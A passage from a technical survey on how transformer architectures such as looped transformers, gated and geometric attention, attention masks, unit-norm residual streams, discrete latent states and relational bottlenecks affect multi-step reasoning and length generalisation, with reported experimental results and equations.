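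The model has no position information beyond the order in which tokens can attend to each other, so something has to indicate which relation comes next. Liang and colleagues found that a relation's vector changes once the model has used it. They call the two states "live" and "consumed". They averaged the difference between the states over steps 5 to 11, which lie within the training range, and used it in a test at step 14:

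- With no intervention, the model completed the step correctly in 93.8% of cases.
- When they gave the relation its consumed state too early, attention skipped it and accuracy fell to 9.4%.
- When they added the average difference back to the consumed state, accuracy returned to 93.8%.
- A random change of the same size left it at 9.4%.

The input tokens were the same, so the state of the relation's vector determined whether the model used that relation. The signal also worked at a step outside the training range, which is good evidence that the model reuses one selection procedure. However, the researchers both estimated and tested the difference on the same 64 chains.

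In the DR-Loop, the position of the current entity moves along the chain. e₁ forms at the position of r₁, e₂ at the position of r₂, and so on, advancing one or two positions per loop. On 14-step chains, the researchers replaced the state at the fifth relation with one from a question that had a different starting entity but the same relations. The final answer changed to the other question's answer in 73.4% of cases.

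The DR-Loop model can use an entity for only a short time. After a few more loops, the logit lens could still identify an early entity in 96.9% of cases, but the model could hardly use it. The probability of the correct next entity, averaged over questions, peaked at 0.65 with a fresh state and 0.04 with an aged one. Adding the average difference between fresh and aged states to the aged state raised its peak to 0.70.

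### Why very long chains fail

Both designs break down on chains much longer than those in training. On 64 chains, the MR-Loop's accuracy was 100% at 11 steps, 70% at 19 and under 2% at 29. The DR-Loop's accuracy fell from 97% to 41% and then 3% over the same lengths, even when the researchers picked the best number of loops after seeing the results.

In the MR-Loop, much of the failure comes from the state that holds the current entity. Liang and colleagues ran a 29-step question alongside a shorter version containing only its first 19 relations. The correct entity at each of steps 12 to 19 is the same in both, but the long run got it right only 5.5% of the time. Copying in the marker's state from the short run just before the step raised accuracy to 83.6%, about the same as in the short run. The difference between live and consumed relations also shrank, to about a third of its earlier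 size by step 23. In the DR-Loop, the model's confidence in the correct intermediate entity fell from 0.98 at step 5 to 0.71 at step 16.

Small errors matter because the model rarely recovers from them. If each step goes wrong with probability h and errors are never repaired, a chain of K steps is entirely correct with probability (1 − h)ᴷ. With h = 5%, that is about 57% of 11-step chains and 23% of 29-step chains. The MR-Loop's decline was much steeper, as one would expect if h grows with length. In a separate sample of 64 chains with 29 steps, the MR-Loop made an error on every one. It later returned to a correct entity in 22 of them, but never stayed correct to the end. Designs that force the state back to one of a fixed set of values are meant to address this weakness.

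### Overthinking

Extra loops can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, which researchers call overthinking. Kohli and colleagues measured how far the correct entity's score exceeded that of its closest rival. This margin rose with each loop, peaked and then shrank. The peak was lower for longer chains, so they had less room for error. The model trained with a varying number of loops lost its margin more slowly, but it too stopped improving on longer chains after about 15 loops. Kohli and colleagues report that re-injecting the input did not fix the problem. A stopping rule avoided some wasted loops by halting only when the prediction had stopped changing and the model was confident in it.

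Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, derived a case of overthinking mathematically. Their model decides which points in a network of N points are connected, directly or through others. Let P be a matrix that spreads each point's weight over its neighbours, and let E be the matrix with 1/N in every cell. After t loops, the trained model computes

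Hₜ = E + γᵐ(P^(3ᵗ) − E), where m = (3ᵗ − 1)/2.

Each loop triples the distance over which information has spread. With γ = 1, the information would spread further on every loop. Training stops after a fixed number of loops, when the spreading is usually incomplete, and a γ slightly below 1 then gives a lower average error. This bias is harmless at first but compounds quickly. If the factor γᵐ is 0.99 after three loops, it is about 0.75 after six and 0.08 after eight. By then Hₜ is close to E, which treats every pair of points alike, and the model starts to report connections that don't exist.

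Only a limited range of loop counts therefore works. Yang and colleagues trained a model with three loops on separate paths of four points. It solved paths of 16 points perfectly with six loops, but failed with fewer or more. They also proved that a single number of test loops, chosen from the training data alone, can solve every test network up to a certain difficulty. The guaranteed number of extra loops grows exponentially with the number of training loops beyond what the hardest training networks need. Yang and colleagues say these are the first guarantees of this kind, but the proofs cover a simplified model with linear attention and no feed-forward layers, trained on the full distribution from a symmetric starting point. In their experiments, models with more training loops could also be harder to train on the same computing budget.

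*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes looped transformers that never find the right answer from those that find it and then lose it in later loops. The models read the rule table of a small automaton followed by a sequence of inputs, and had to give the automaton's state and output. In the models analysed, the answer at position k first became correct at loop k. Models trained to give the final answer for 32 inputs at loop 32 were always correct at that loop, but only 61% correct one loop later and 22% correct at loop 64. These models re-inject the input, but this did not prevent the loss here either.

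Zhou and colleagues largely fixed this by scoring one random position per training example instead of always scoring the last. The model reaches the answer for an early position long before loop 32, so it now had to keep answers as well as compute them. It retained 99.8% of its final answers at loop 64. However, the method requires labels for intermediate steps.

Even when an answer stayed readable in a position's state, the model could not always use that state right away. When the researchers froze each position's state at the loop where its answer first became correct, accuracy on the final answer fell from 100% to 4%. Freezing two loops later restored it to 99.8%. In the DR-Loop the timing was reversed, and a state worked when fresh but failed after more loops. In both cases, a researcher's ability to read the answer was a poor guide to whether the model could build on it. Designs that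 save computation by halting each position as soon as its answer looks settled could therefore lose accuracy.

### Correct answers without the full chain

A model can also answer long questions correctly without following the whole chain if the task lets it ignore the early steps. This happened with an earlier version of Kohli and colleagues' data, where models trained on chains of up to 40 steps also did well on chains of 80. They took a 60-step question, swapped in activations from another question one position at a time, and found that the swaps mattered mainly near the end of the chain. The last few relations often determined the answer, so the model had learned a shortcut solution that mapped those relations directly to the answer.

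Modular arithmetic shows how this can happen. Liang and colleagues gave their models a starting number s₀ and a series of multipliers, with the rule

sₖ = (sₖ₋₁ × xₖ + 1) mod M,

where "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. Take M = 6 and a multiplier of 3. The starting values 0, 2 and 4 all lead to 1, and the values 1, 3 and 5 all lead to 4. The step preserves only whether the number was even or odd. If the next multiplier is 2, then 1 and 4 both lead to 3. Any chain that ends with the multipliers 3 and 2 therefore has the answer 3, whatever came before, and a model that has learned this can skip the rest.

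With M = 7 and the same multiplier of 3, the values 0 to 6 lead to 1, 4, 0, 3, 6, 2 and 5, which are all different. A step merges values only when its multiplier shares a factor with M. If M is prime, this happens only when the multiplier is a multiple of M, such as 0, so every other step preserves all the information. If M is composite, some multipliers discard information and others, such as 5 when M = 6, do not.

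The models' success at lengths beyond training largely followed this division:

| Modulus | Type | MR-Loop generalised | DR-Loop generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Prime | Yes | No |
| 19, 29 | Prime | No | No |
| 25, 30, 35, 40 | Composite | Yes | Yes |
| 50 | Composite | Yes | No |

Logit lens readings suggest that the MR-Loop succeeds in different ways with the two moduli. With modulus 11, its intermediate values were readable through almost the whole chain. With modulus 50, it also answered longer problems correctly, but the early values were hard to read, and values became clear only near the end. This would be expected if the model drops information it doesn't need, but it could also be storing the values in a form that the logit lens misses.

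Correct answers at new lengths therefore don't prove step-by-step retrieval. The evidence is much stronger when the task blocks this shortcut. After discovering the problem, Kohli and colleagues rebuilt their data so that no relation maps two entities to the same one. This preserves information along the chain, so a model can no longer infer the answer from the last few relations alone. Their results on chains of up to 24 steps come from this version. Liang and colleagues' entity chains have the same property, and on them the MR-Loop generalised in all six configurations tested and the DR-Loop in three.

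### Looped language models

Language models have to store many separate facts, and having only a small set of shared weights makes this harder. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared looped models with two baselines, one with the same number of stored layers and one with the same effective depth and therefore the same computation.

On synthetic tasks, accuracy depended far more on depth than on the number of parameters. A single layer looped 12 times added 32 three-digit numbers with 99.6% accuracy, close to the 100% of an ordinary 12-layer model. The same layer applied once scored zero. In another task, the model had to follow a chain of 32 references back through a sequence of letters. One layer looped six times reached 99.5%, compared with 99.6% for an ordinary six-layer model and 49% for a single layer applied once.

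Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of text. The full-size baseline had 24 layers and a billion parameters, and the looped models reached the same effective depth by repeating 4, 6, 8 or 12 stored layers. The looped models were worse than the baseline at recalling facts from memory and at predicting text, as measured by perplexity. On reasoning tasks they came much closer to the baseline and sometimes beat it. Sharing weights thus seems to trade memory for reasoning. To reduce this tradeoff, they also trained ordinary models with a penalty that pushes layers to resemble each other, which improved reasoning without harming perplexity.

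Whether looping is worth the extra computation depends on which ordinary model the looped one is compared with. In 2025, the looped language model Ouro had up to 2.6 billion parameters and used four loops, while Huginn had 3.5 billion and used 32. Looping a model N times multiplies its training computation by about N, as Gao, Chen and colleagues note in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026). They estimate that a fair comparison for the larger Ouro is an ordinary model with about 10 billion parameters, and for Huginn one with 112 billion. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters beat an ordinary one of the same size on all 12 benchmarks. It also approached a 3.9-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading comprehension when both used the same computation to produce answers, but the looped model took 1.4 times as much computation to train.

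The looped models of 2026 are larger and have been tested more strictly. They are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many feed-forward blocks and a router activates only a few for each token. Gao and colleagues compared a looped model with 20 billion parameters to an ordinary one with 30 billion, matching the two by measured training time. The looped model overtook the ordinary one after about 600 billion training tokens. By a rough count, it performed about 1.4 times as many operations, but these fit into the same time because it needed less memory.

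*Scaling Looped MoE Language Models under Matched Budgets* (Bai, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares looped models with ordinary ones that have the same number of parameters and use the same amount of computation. The looped models run their opening and closing layers once and loop only the layers in between. The parameters saved by sharing layers are used for additional experts. After a trillion training tokens, the looped model with 69 billion parameters beat its ordinary counterpart by an average of 1.16 percentage points on four benchmarks, and the one with 51 billion did so by 2.29 points. At the same total depth, two loops worked better than more, and Gao and colleagues also settled on two.

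These gains are modest, and benchmark averages don't show whether a model looks up a second fact in the same weights as the first. None of these comparisons reserves facts for one-step questions, as Kohli and colleagues did. According to Kohli and colleagues, a logit-lens study of Huginn by Lu and colleagues (2025) found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning in its hidden states. The order of the loops also matters. Gao and colleagues repeat each layer twice before moving on to the next. This is efficient and scored better than looping the whole stack in their long training runs. But a bridge entity that emerges in a late layer is never passed back to the early ones, so the problem that Wang and colleagues found in ordinary transformers remains.

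## Gates, masks and other constraints inside the transformer

A looped transformer can apply the same lookup at every step, but looping alone doesn't control which positions act at a given step, or which of several matching items they read. *The Neural Data Router* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) adds this control by giving each position a gate and changing how attention chooses among matches. Designs from 2025 and 2026 constrain the attention mask, the length of the network's vectors or the values that intermediate states can take. Each of these constraints builds in some of the designer's knowledge of the task, so a high score may partly reflect that knowledge.

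### The copy gate and geometric attention

Csordás and colleagues started from a looped transformer that runs at least one layer for each step in the longest chain of dependent operations. They added a copy gate, which lets a position keep its contents until its inputs are ready, and geometric attention, which favours the nearest match.

Let hᵢ be the vector at position i and H the vectors at all positions. A layer with a copy gate computes

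aᵢ = LayerNorm(Attention(hᵢ, H) + hᵢ)

ĥᵢ = LayerNorm(FFN_data(aᵢ))

gᵢ = σ(FFN_gate(aᵢ))

new hᵢ = gᵢ ⊙ ĥᵢ + (1 − gᵢ) ⊙ hᵢ.

LayerNorm rescales a vector, each FFN is a small feed-forward network, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component. The layer computes a new vector ĥᵢ, and the gate gᵢ sets how much of it replaces the old one. If the gate is 0, the position passes through the layer unchanged. An ordinary transformer layer always adds its results to the old vector, so it has no direct way to skip a position.

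The gate depends on aᵢ, which includes what attention has just gathered from other positions. A position's gate can therefore stay closed until the value required at that position appears elsewhere. The gate's bias starts at −3, and σ(−3) is about 0.05, so an untrained network mostly copies.

Ordinary attention divides its weight among all matching positions. Geometric attention first computes a separate probability that each position j matches the query at i, and then discounts it by every match that lies closer:

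Pᵢⱼ = σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), and Aᵢⱼ = Pᵢⱼ × Πₖ (1 − Pᵢₖ), where k runs over the positions closer to i than j is.

The weight Aᵢⱼ is thus the probability that position j matches and no nearer position does. If three positions each match with probability 0.9, the nearest gets a weight of 0.9, the next 0.09 and the third 0.009. Ordinary attention would give three identical keys a third of the weight each, and each share would shrink as a longer input added more such keys. Csordás and colleagues also added a learned term that lets each position give more weight to its left or right side, which they found crucial.

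### Tracing a nested lookup

Their main test was compositional table lookup, which uses eight symbols, written as three-bit strings, and nine functions, written as letters. Each function is a random one-to-one table from symbols to symbols. The input "b a d 101" means b(a(d(101))), and the model has to give the final symbol but gets no labels for the intermediate steps.

Suppose d maps 101 to 110, a maps 110 to 011, and b maps 011 to 000. The answer is read from a marker at the end of the input, and the ideal computation is as follows.

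| | Position of b | Position of a | Position of d | Position of 101 | End marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | b | a | d | 101 | – |
| After step 1 | b | a | 110 | 101 | – |
| After step 2 | b | 011 | 110 | 101 | – |
| After step 3 | 000 | 011 | 110 | 101 | – |
| After step 4 | 000 | 011 | 110 | 101 | 000 |

Each function attends to its right-hand neighbour. In step 1, only d has a symbol next to it, so only its gate opens, and a and b stay unchanged. The symbol 110 then appears next to a, so a's gate opens in step 2, and b's opens in step 3. Without a gate, the network would transform b's vector twice before b had an input, and would have to preserve the function's identity through both transformations.

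In the examples that Csordás and colleagues displayed, the trained network's gates opened one after another as inputs became ready, and the end marker attended to the last function to be applied. The researchers did not run causal interventions, so these patterns are only suggestive evidence of the mechanism.

### Results on deeper problems

Csordás and colleagues added two tasks whose operations form a tree instead of a chain. One consists of nested additions and multiplications modulo 10. The other, a variant of the ListOps benchmark, nests minimum, maximum, median and sum operations on lists of digits. For example, the median of 4, 8, 5 and max(8, 4, 9) is 6, after rounding down.

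A model can often solve a list operation without computing everything inside it. For example, if a list contains a 9, its maximum is 9, whatever a nested list returns. The researchers therefore measured depth only along branches that affect the result. This blocks the kind of shortcut that let looped models ignore the early steps of a chain.

The table gives mean test accuracy over five seeds. The relative transformer encodes the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions. The bidirectional LSTM reads the input in both directions.

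| Task | Training depth | Test depth | Transformer | Relative transformer | Bidirectional LSTM | Neural Data Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookup, first function first | 1–5 | 9–10 | 13% | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Table lookup, last function first | 1–5 | 9–10 | 12% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | Up to 5 | 7–8 | 47% | 77% | 82% | 98% |
| ListOps | Up to 5 | 7–8 | 74% | 79% | 57% | 99% |

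(For arithmetic and ListOps, the paper's appendix gives the test depth as 7 only.)

At the training depths, the relative transformer scored at least 98% on every task, so testing only at those depths would have missed the problem. On longer table lookups, both transformer baselines scored much closer to the 12.5% expected from guessing. The bidirectional LSTM solved table lookup because one of its two reading directions always matches the order of computation. It fell well behind the Neural Data Router on tree-structured tasks, where no single direction matches that order.

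### What each component contributes

Removing the gate made the model fail on longer table lookups in either order. When it had the gate but not geometric attention, its results depended on how it encoded positions.

| Variant | First function first | Last function first |
|---|---|---|
| Relative positions, no gate | 23% | 13% |
| Relative positions with gate | 99% | 19% |
| Choice of absolute or relative positions, with gate | 98% | 98% |
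| Geometric attention, no gate | 16% | 15% |
| Geometric attention with gate | 100% | 100% |

The second row shows a shortcut solution. The network had learned to find the last function by its distance from the end marker. When that function comes first in the input, the distance grows with the length of the problem. Reading the answer from the first position instead of the last reversed the result, as expected, to 17% and 100%. A variant that could use either absolute or relative positions at each position fixed the failure in both orders, but it reached only 80% on arithmetic and 90% on ListOps.

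The Neural Data Router's accuracy on longer table lookups also depended on its number of layers. With 12 or 14 layers, it solved nearly all of them in either order. With 10 layers it scored 75% in one order and 62% in the other, and with 8 layers about 24%, although all these networks were perfect on lookups of the depths used in training. These results are consistent with a network that applies one function per layer and needs about two more layers for other work.

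The researchers also tested whether a learned stopping rule could replace the gate, with each position stopping at its own time, after at most 14 steps. After twice the usual training, the relative transformer with this rule reached 99% when the first function to be applied came first. No variant with a stopping rule exceeded 45% in the other order. The rule lets a position finish early but doesn't let it delay its start, which the task requires.

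The gated networks were larger than the baselines. For table lookup, they had 14 layers and vectors of 256 numbers, while the baselines had 11 layers and vectors of 128 numbers. For ListOps, they had 20 layers and the baselines had 6. Csordás and colleagues report that they could not train larger baselines well, even on problems of familiar depth. They also tuned the gated networks on problems deeper than those in training, and the baselines on a mixture of familiar and deeper ones. Some of the advantage could therefore come from size and tuning, but the number of layers alone can't explain it, because the networks with the stopping rule could also run for 14 steps.

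Csordás and colleagues built in a preference for nearby matches and chose the number of layers based on the depth of the problems. They trained the ListOps model with 20 layers and ran it with 24 at test time. The network had to learn the tables, the order of the operations and which branches to process in parallel, all from final answers. They did not test a task in which the correct item lies behind a nearer one that also matches. In such a task, geometric attention would favour the wrong item unless the network learned keys that distinguished the two.

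### Putting a prior in the attention mask

An attention mask can supply much more specific knowledge, namely which positions should interact. *Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used one to counter a preference for overly simple rules. In the paper's clearest example, the inputs are 1 or −1, the correct output is their product x₁x₂, and the training data never contain the case where both are −1.

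| x₁ | x₂ | Correct rule: x₁x₂ | Simpler rule: x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 (unseen) | 1 | −3 |

Both rules fit the training data perfectly. The degree of a rule is the largest number of variables it multiplies together, so the correct rule has degree 2 and the simpler one has degree 1. Transformers tend to learn the lowest-degree rule that fits the data, called the minimum-degree interpolator, which is a shortcut solution here.

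Ma and colleagues added a trainable matrix M to the attention formula:

attention weights = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + log σ(M)).

Q and K contain the query and key vectors, each of length d, and softmax makes the weights add up to 1. Before softmax, the mask in effect multiplies the weight of each pair of positions by σ(m), where m is the pair's entry in M. An entry of 20 leaves the weight almost unchanged, while −20 shrinks it to about two billionths of its original value. For the product task, the researchers set the mask so that only the first two input positions interact.

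They also tried two existing methods of building the same attention pattern into the initial query and key weights. The table gives accuracy on unseen inputs, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | Standard transformer | Pattern in query and key weights (better method) | Pattern in mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two inputs | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Majority of three inputs | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| Sum of products of three neighbouring inputs | 4% | 59% | 99% |

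On a fourth task, a weighted sum of three products, the mask reduced the error on unseen inputs from 15.0 to 5.4. The masked model's error on seen inputs was much lower, about 0.0003, so it had still not found the correct rule.

The extra parameters don't explain the gains. Masks that started with random values or all zeros still scored 0% on the product task. A correct mask that stayed fixed during training averaged 80% on that task and did as well as the trainable mask on the other two tasks in the table.

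On the product task, the masked model and the models with the pattern in their query and key weights started almost equally close to the target. Ma and colleagues measured how far attention moved from its starting pattern, with zero meaning no change. The models with the pattern in their weights had moved by more than 2.8 after ten passes through the data, while the masked model had moved by only 0.05 at the end of training.

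Queries and keys also have to represent the content of the tokens, so updates that help fit the training data can erase the initial pattern. The mask has its own parameters, and these receive very small gradients. If pᵢ is the attention weight on position i and mⱼ the mask entry for position j, then

∂pᵢ/∂mⱼ = pᵢ(δᵢⱼ − pⱼ)σ(−mⱼ),

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. For an open entry of 20, the last factor is about two billionths. For a closed entry, pⱼ is close to zero, so the gradient is tiny there as well. The derivatives for queries and keys contain no such factor. Ma and colleagues don't conclude from this that the optimiser always takes smaller steps on the mask, because an optimiser can rescale gradients.

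The prior also had to be strong. On the product task, masks with starting values of ±1 or ±5 scored 0% on the unseen case. Values of ±10 gave 59% on average, with very large differences between runs, and only ±20 was reliable.

These constraints rely heavily on the designer's knowledge of the task. For the product task, the mask marks the two relevant inputs. For the majority task, Ma and colleagues worked out the lower-degree shortcut in advance and blocked the pairwise interactions it needs. They call this "in effect an oracle assumption" and note that suitable patterns are less obvious for language.

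They did not test a deliberately wrong mask. The nearest evidence comes from image classification, where the mask favoured neighbouring parts of the image. On ImageNet-100, a benchmark with 100 classes, a fixed mask improved accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and a trainable one by 2.4. Training can therefore improve an approximate mask, but the tiny gradients that preserve a correct mask could also preserve a wrong one.

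The mask also reduced the number of examples needed for arithmetic. The researchers trained models to add three-digit numbers from 0.4% of all pairs, or about 4,000 examples. Accuracy on the remaining pairs was 60% with a mask that aligned the digits and 1% without it. For multiplication, with 3% of the pairs, accuracy was 78% with the mask and 7% without it. The test pairs came from the same distribution as the training pairs, so these results show faster learning but do not show generalisation to new kinds of input.

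### Removing vector magnitude

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, used a geometric constraint to try to remove the long delay between memorisation and generalisation. Yildirim hypothesised that a standard transformer memorises examples partly by using the lengths of its vectors, and that a network restricted to using their directions would find the general rule sooner.

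Yildirim connects this with a theory of grokking that relates the delay to the size of the weights:

delay ∝ (1/γ) × log(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_gen‖²).

Here ‖θ_mem‖ and ‖θ_gen‖ are the sizes of the weights in the memorising and generalising solutions, and γ is the rate at which weight decay shrinks them. If the two sizes are equal, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero and the delay disappears.

The design rescales every vector in the residual stream to length 1, both before each component of a layer and after adding that component's result:

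Π(x) = x/‖x‖, h ← Π(h + Attention(h)), h ← Π(h + FFN(h)).

Each possible answer has a vector, and its output score depends only on the angle between that vector and the final vector, with the result multiplied by 10. The network therefore can't reduce its training loss by making these scores ever larger.

Addition modulo 113 suits this geometry because the numbers can be placed around a circle, like hours on a clock, and added by adding their angles. Yildirim trained one-layer transformers on 30% of all pairs, with ten seeds per design. Two standard designs needed on average 54,160 and 51,240 passes through the data to generalise, while the constrained network needed about 2,400. On modular multiplication, which has a similar circular structure, the constrained network generalised about 13 times faster.

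All the networks reached 100% on addition, so the constraint affected only how soon they generalised. Its advantage depended on the training settings. With a learning rate six times higher, the standard networks generalised after about 7,500 passes, and the constrained one, trained without weight decay, did so after 820.

To check how the networks computed the sum, Yildirim kept only the five strongest frequencies in their outputs. Each frequency corresponds to a different way of winding the numbers around the circle. Accuracy stayed above 99% in both standard and constrained networks, so the constraint seems to have led to the usual solution earlier rather than to a different one.

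Yildirim removed the lookup by fixing attention at one third for each of the three input tokens, so the network could only average them. A standard network with this change generalised without the long delay in all ten runs. Order doesn't matter in addition, so an average is enough. Fixed, uniform attention is the opposite of geometric attention, and it suits a task that needs no structured retrieval.

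Both designs used earlier findings about how transformers solve this task. Supplying the solution more directly added little. When Yildirim also initialised part of each number's vector with its coordinates on five such circles, the time to generalise fell from about 2,500 to 2,100 passes.

Yildirim also tested the constraint on a task it was not expected to suit, combining two rearrangements of five objects. The order in which they are combined affects the result, and successful networks are known to rely on discrete groupings of the rearrangements instead of positions on a circle. Each of the two standard designs generalised in eight of ten runs, after about 40,000 passes on average. The constrained network failed to generalise in all ten runs, with or without weight decay. Its training accuracy reached 100%, but its test accuracy stayed close to chance. Fixing attention at equal weights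 did not make it generalise.

This failure also weakens the proposed explanation for the success on addition. The constrained network could still memorise the rearrangement data perfectly, so removing vector length from the residual stream doesn't make memorisation impossible. As Yildirim acknowledges, the design fixes the lengths of activations but not the size of most weights. The speed-up may come more from a good fit between the geometry and modular arithmetic than from the loss of memorising solutions.

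The negative result doesn't show that unit-length vectors are incompatible with the task in principle. Yildirim stopped training after 100,000 passes, and used a single learning rate because none of the networks had converged at the lower ones. nGPT, a language model design that applies the unit-length constraint less rigidly, trained 4 to 20 times faster than a standard transformer. Yildirim attributes its success on varied text to adjustable scaling factors that let the network loosen the constraint, but did not test this by removing them.

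### Discrete states and error correction

Looped models fail on long chains partly because small errors build up in the state that carries the intermediate result. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* by forcing each state back to one of a fixed set of values.

Their task is a set of equations modulo 23, such as:

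x₇ = 20; x₄₂ = 2; x₈₈ = 6; x₂₃ = x₇ + x₄₂; x₉₁ = x₄₂ + x₈₈; x₁₀₁ = x₂₃ × x₉₁

The starting values have depth 1. The variables x₂₃ = 22 and x₉₁ = 8 have depth 2, and x₁₀₁ = 15 has depth 3. Training problems had up to 32 variables and test problems up to 128. A problem counted as solved only if every value was correct.

Altabaa and colleagues combined four mechanisms:

- **Recurrence.** The model is a looped transformer whose number of loops grows with the depth of the problem.
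- **Labels for every step.** After loop t, training scores the values of all variables with depth t or less. The loss is Σₜ Σᵢ 1{depth(xᵢ) ≤ t} · ℓ(W hᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾, value(xᵢ)), where W reads a value from the state hᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ and ℓ measures the error.
- **Discrete states.** After each loop, the model picks the most likely entry for each of four slots: the type of token, the variable's name, the operation and the value. It then builds the next loop's input from those choices alone.
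- **Error correction.** During training, the researchers occasionally replace some of the stored values with wrong ones, so the model has to learn to repair them.

Suppose the state for x₂₃ has drifted slightly but is still closest to 22. Replacing it with the standard vector for 22 removes the drift. But if the state has drifted closer to 21, the same step turns a small error into a definite wrong value, so error correction is also useful.

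The researchers compared designs with different combinations of these mechanisms.

| Design | Labels for steps | Discrete states | Trained on corrupted states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | No | No | No | Fails beyond small problems, even at training sizes |
| Looped transformer, fixed number of loops | No | No | No | Slightly better, but also fails beyond small problems |
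| Transformer that writes out its steps | Yes | No | No | Nearly perfect up to 32 variables, then works only to about 40 |
| Looped transformer, loops scaled to depth | Yes | No | No | Goes further, but declines gradually |
| Same | Yes | Yes | No | Clearly better on large problems |
| Same | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly perfect up to 128 variables |

Recurrence without step labels was therefore not enough. The looped models with labels did much better, but they also ran for more loops on deeper problems, while the unlabelled one ran for a fixed number. The effect of the labels therefore can't be separated from the effect of the extra loops in this experiment.

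The evidence for an architectural effect is better among the models that all received labels. The transformer that wrote out its steps also learned from worked solutions, but it generalised less far than the looped models. The comparison between continuous and discrete states comes closest to isolating one architectural change, because both designs used the same labels and loss. However, discrete states also allowed a different training procedure, in which the researchers feed the correct state into each loop instead of the state the model predicted.

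Error correction depends on both the training data and the architecture. A model trained only on correct states did not repair its mistakes, and its attention lost focus if it ran longer than the problem required. Training on corrupted states brought no significant improvement when the repeated block had two layers, but worked with four. The best model with error correction was also wider than the best one without it, so the last two rows of the table compare models of different sizes.

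No design combined discrete states with training on final answers alone. Such a model would be harder to train, because picking a single best value passes no gradient back to earlier loops. It is unclear whether discrete states would help a model learn the steps from final answers alone.

Altabaa and colleagues then examined a two-layer model with discrete states but no error correction, trained on addition and chosen as the best of several seeds. They varied the names and values in an equation and measured which attention heads responded. Some heads in the first layer copied the variables' names to the position of the result. Heads in the second layer used those names to find the values, which is structured retrieval by key, and the feed-forward layer added the values. They changed the model's inputs, which tests the mechanism less directly than swapping internal activations would.

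Retrieval also rarely failed. The researchers counted 40 errors in about 23,000 test examples with 128 variables. Thirty were addition mistakes, nine came from attending to the wrong variable, and one came from copying the wrong value.

The second-layer heads attended to the first occurrence of a variable, where the model computes its value. Later equations may mention the variable again, closer to where the value is used. The Neural Data Router's geometric attention favours the nearest match, so it would have to learn to skip these later mentions and may not suit this task.

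Altabaa and colleagues supplied more of the procedure than the Neural Data Router's designers did. They chose the order of computation, a separate slot for each kind of information and the number of loops, and they gave the correct value at every step. The network still had to learn how to find the values and do the arithmetic. They tested this design on only one family of synthetic problems, whose intermediate results all come from a short list of values known in advance.

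## Attention that carries relations instead of content

In ordinary attention, each position receives the content of the positions it attends to. Later layers can then learn rules about particular tokens, which fail when those tokens are replaced with new ones. In several designs, attention instead gives a position a comparison between two items.

### The relational bottleneck

Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, define a relational bottleneck as any mechanism that lets only relations between items through to later processing. Their example is the pattern ABA, in which the first and third items match and the second differs. A network could learn this pattern from "dog, cat, dog" by learning something about dogs and cats. A bottleneck prevents that by replacing the items with comparisons:

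r(xᵢ, xⱼ) = φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ),

where φ is a learned encoder that turns each item into a vector. Suppose the encoder gives matching items a product of 1 and different items a product of 0.

| Input | First and second | First and third | Second and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat, dog (familiar) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| plane, car, plane (new) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| plane, car, car (new) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Later layers receive only these numbers, so they must treat the first two inputs alike. What they learned about ABA from animals applies to vehicles without further training. But the encoder still has to compare the new items correctly. If it maps planes and cars to nearly the same vector, "plane, car, plane" is represented as AAA.

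Webb and colleagues call a task relational if the comparisons contain all the information in the input that helps predict the answer. On such a task, the bottleneck removes many shortcut solutions and keeps the intended one.

How a model compares items also affects whether it can take shortcuts. The Relation Network, an earlier design, feeds each pair of items into a general feed-forward network, which can pass on details of a single item. Webb and colleagues report that this makes it prone to shortcuts, and they prefer products of vectors because these are inherently comparisons. That argument is weaker for asymmetric relations such as "greater than", which need a different encoder for each item in the pair. One of these encoders could in principle give every item the same vector, and the product would then depend only on a feature of the other item.

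The best evidence on new items comes from the Emergent Symbol Binding Network of 2021, a recurrent network with an external memory, not a transformer. It compares each new item with those in memory and retrieves an abstract role vector stored alongside the matches. The part that produces the answer never receives the items themselves. Researchers trained the network on identity rules such as ABA, using up to 100 objects. Most rival networks also did well when training included all the objects, but only this one generalised when training left out 95 objects and the test used only those. The networks that failed included a transformer and an LSTM.

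### The Abstractor

Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, built the bottleneck into a transformer module called the Abstractor. It works in five steps:

1. It computes a query qᵢ and a key kⱼ from the input items, as ordinary attention does.
2. It multiplies them to get the relation between two items, Rᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ.
3. It gives each item a symbol sⱼ, a vector that identifies the item without describing it. In the simplest version, the first item always gets s₁, the second s₂, and so on.
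4. It adds up the symbols, weighted by the relations.
5. A feed-forward layer processes the result.

Only the values differ from ordinary attention:

ordinary attention: outputᵢ = Σⱼ ρ(R)ᵢⱼ W_v xⱼ

relational cross-attention: outputᵢ = Σⱼ ρ(R)ᵢⱼ sⱼ.

Here W_v is the usual value matrix, and ρ is either softmax or a function applied to each relation separately.

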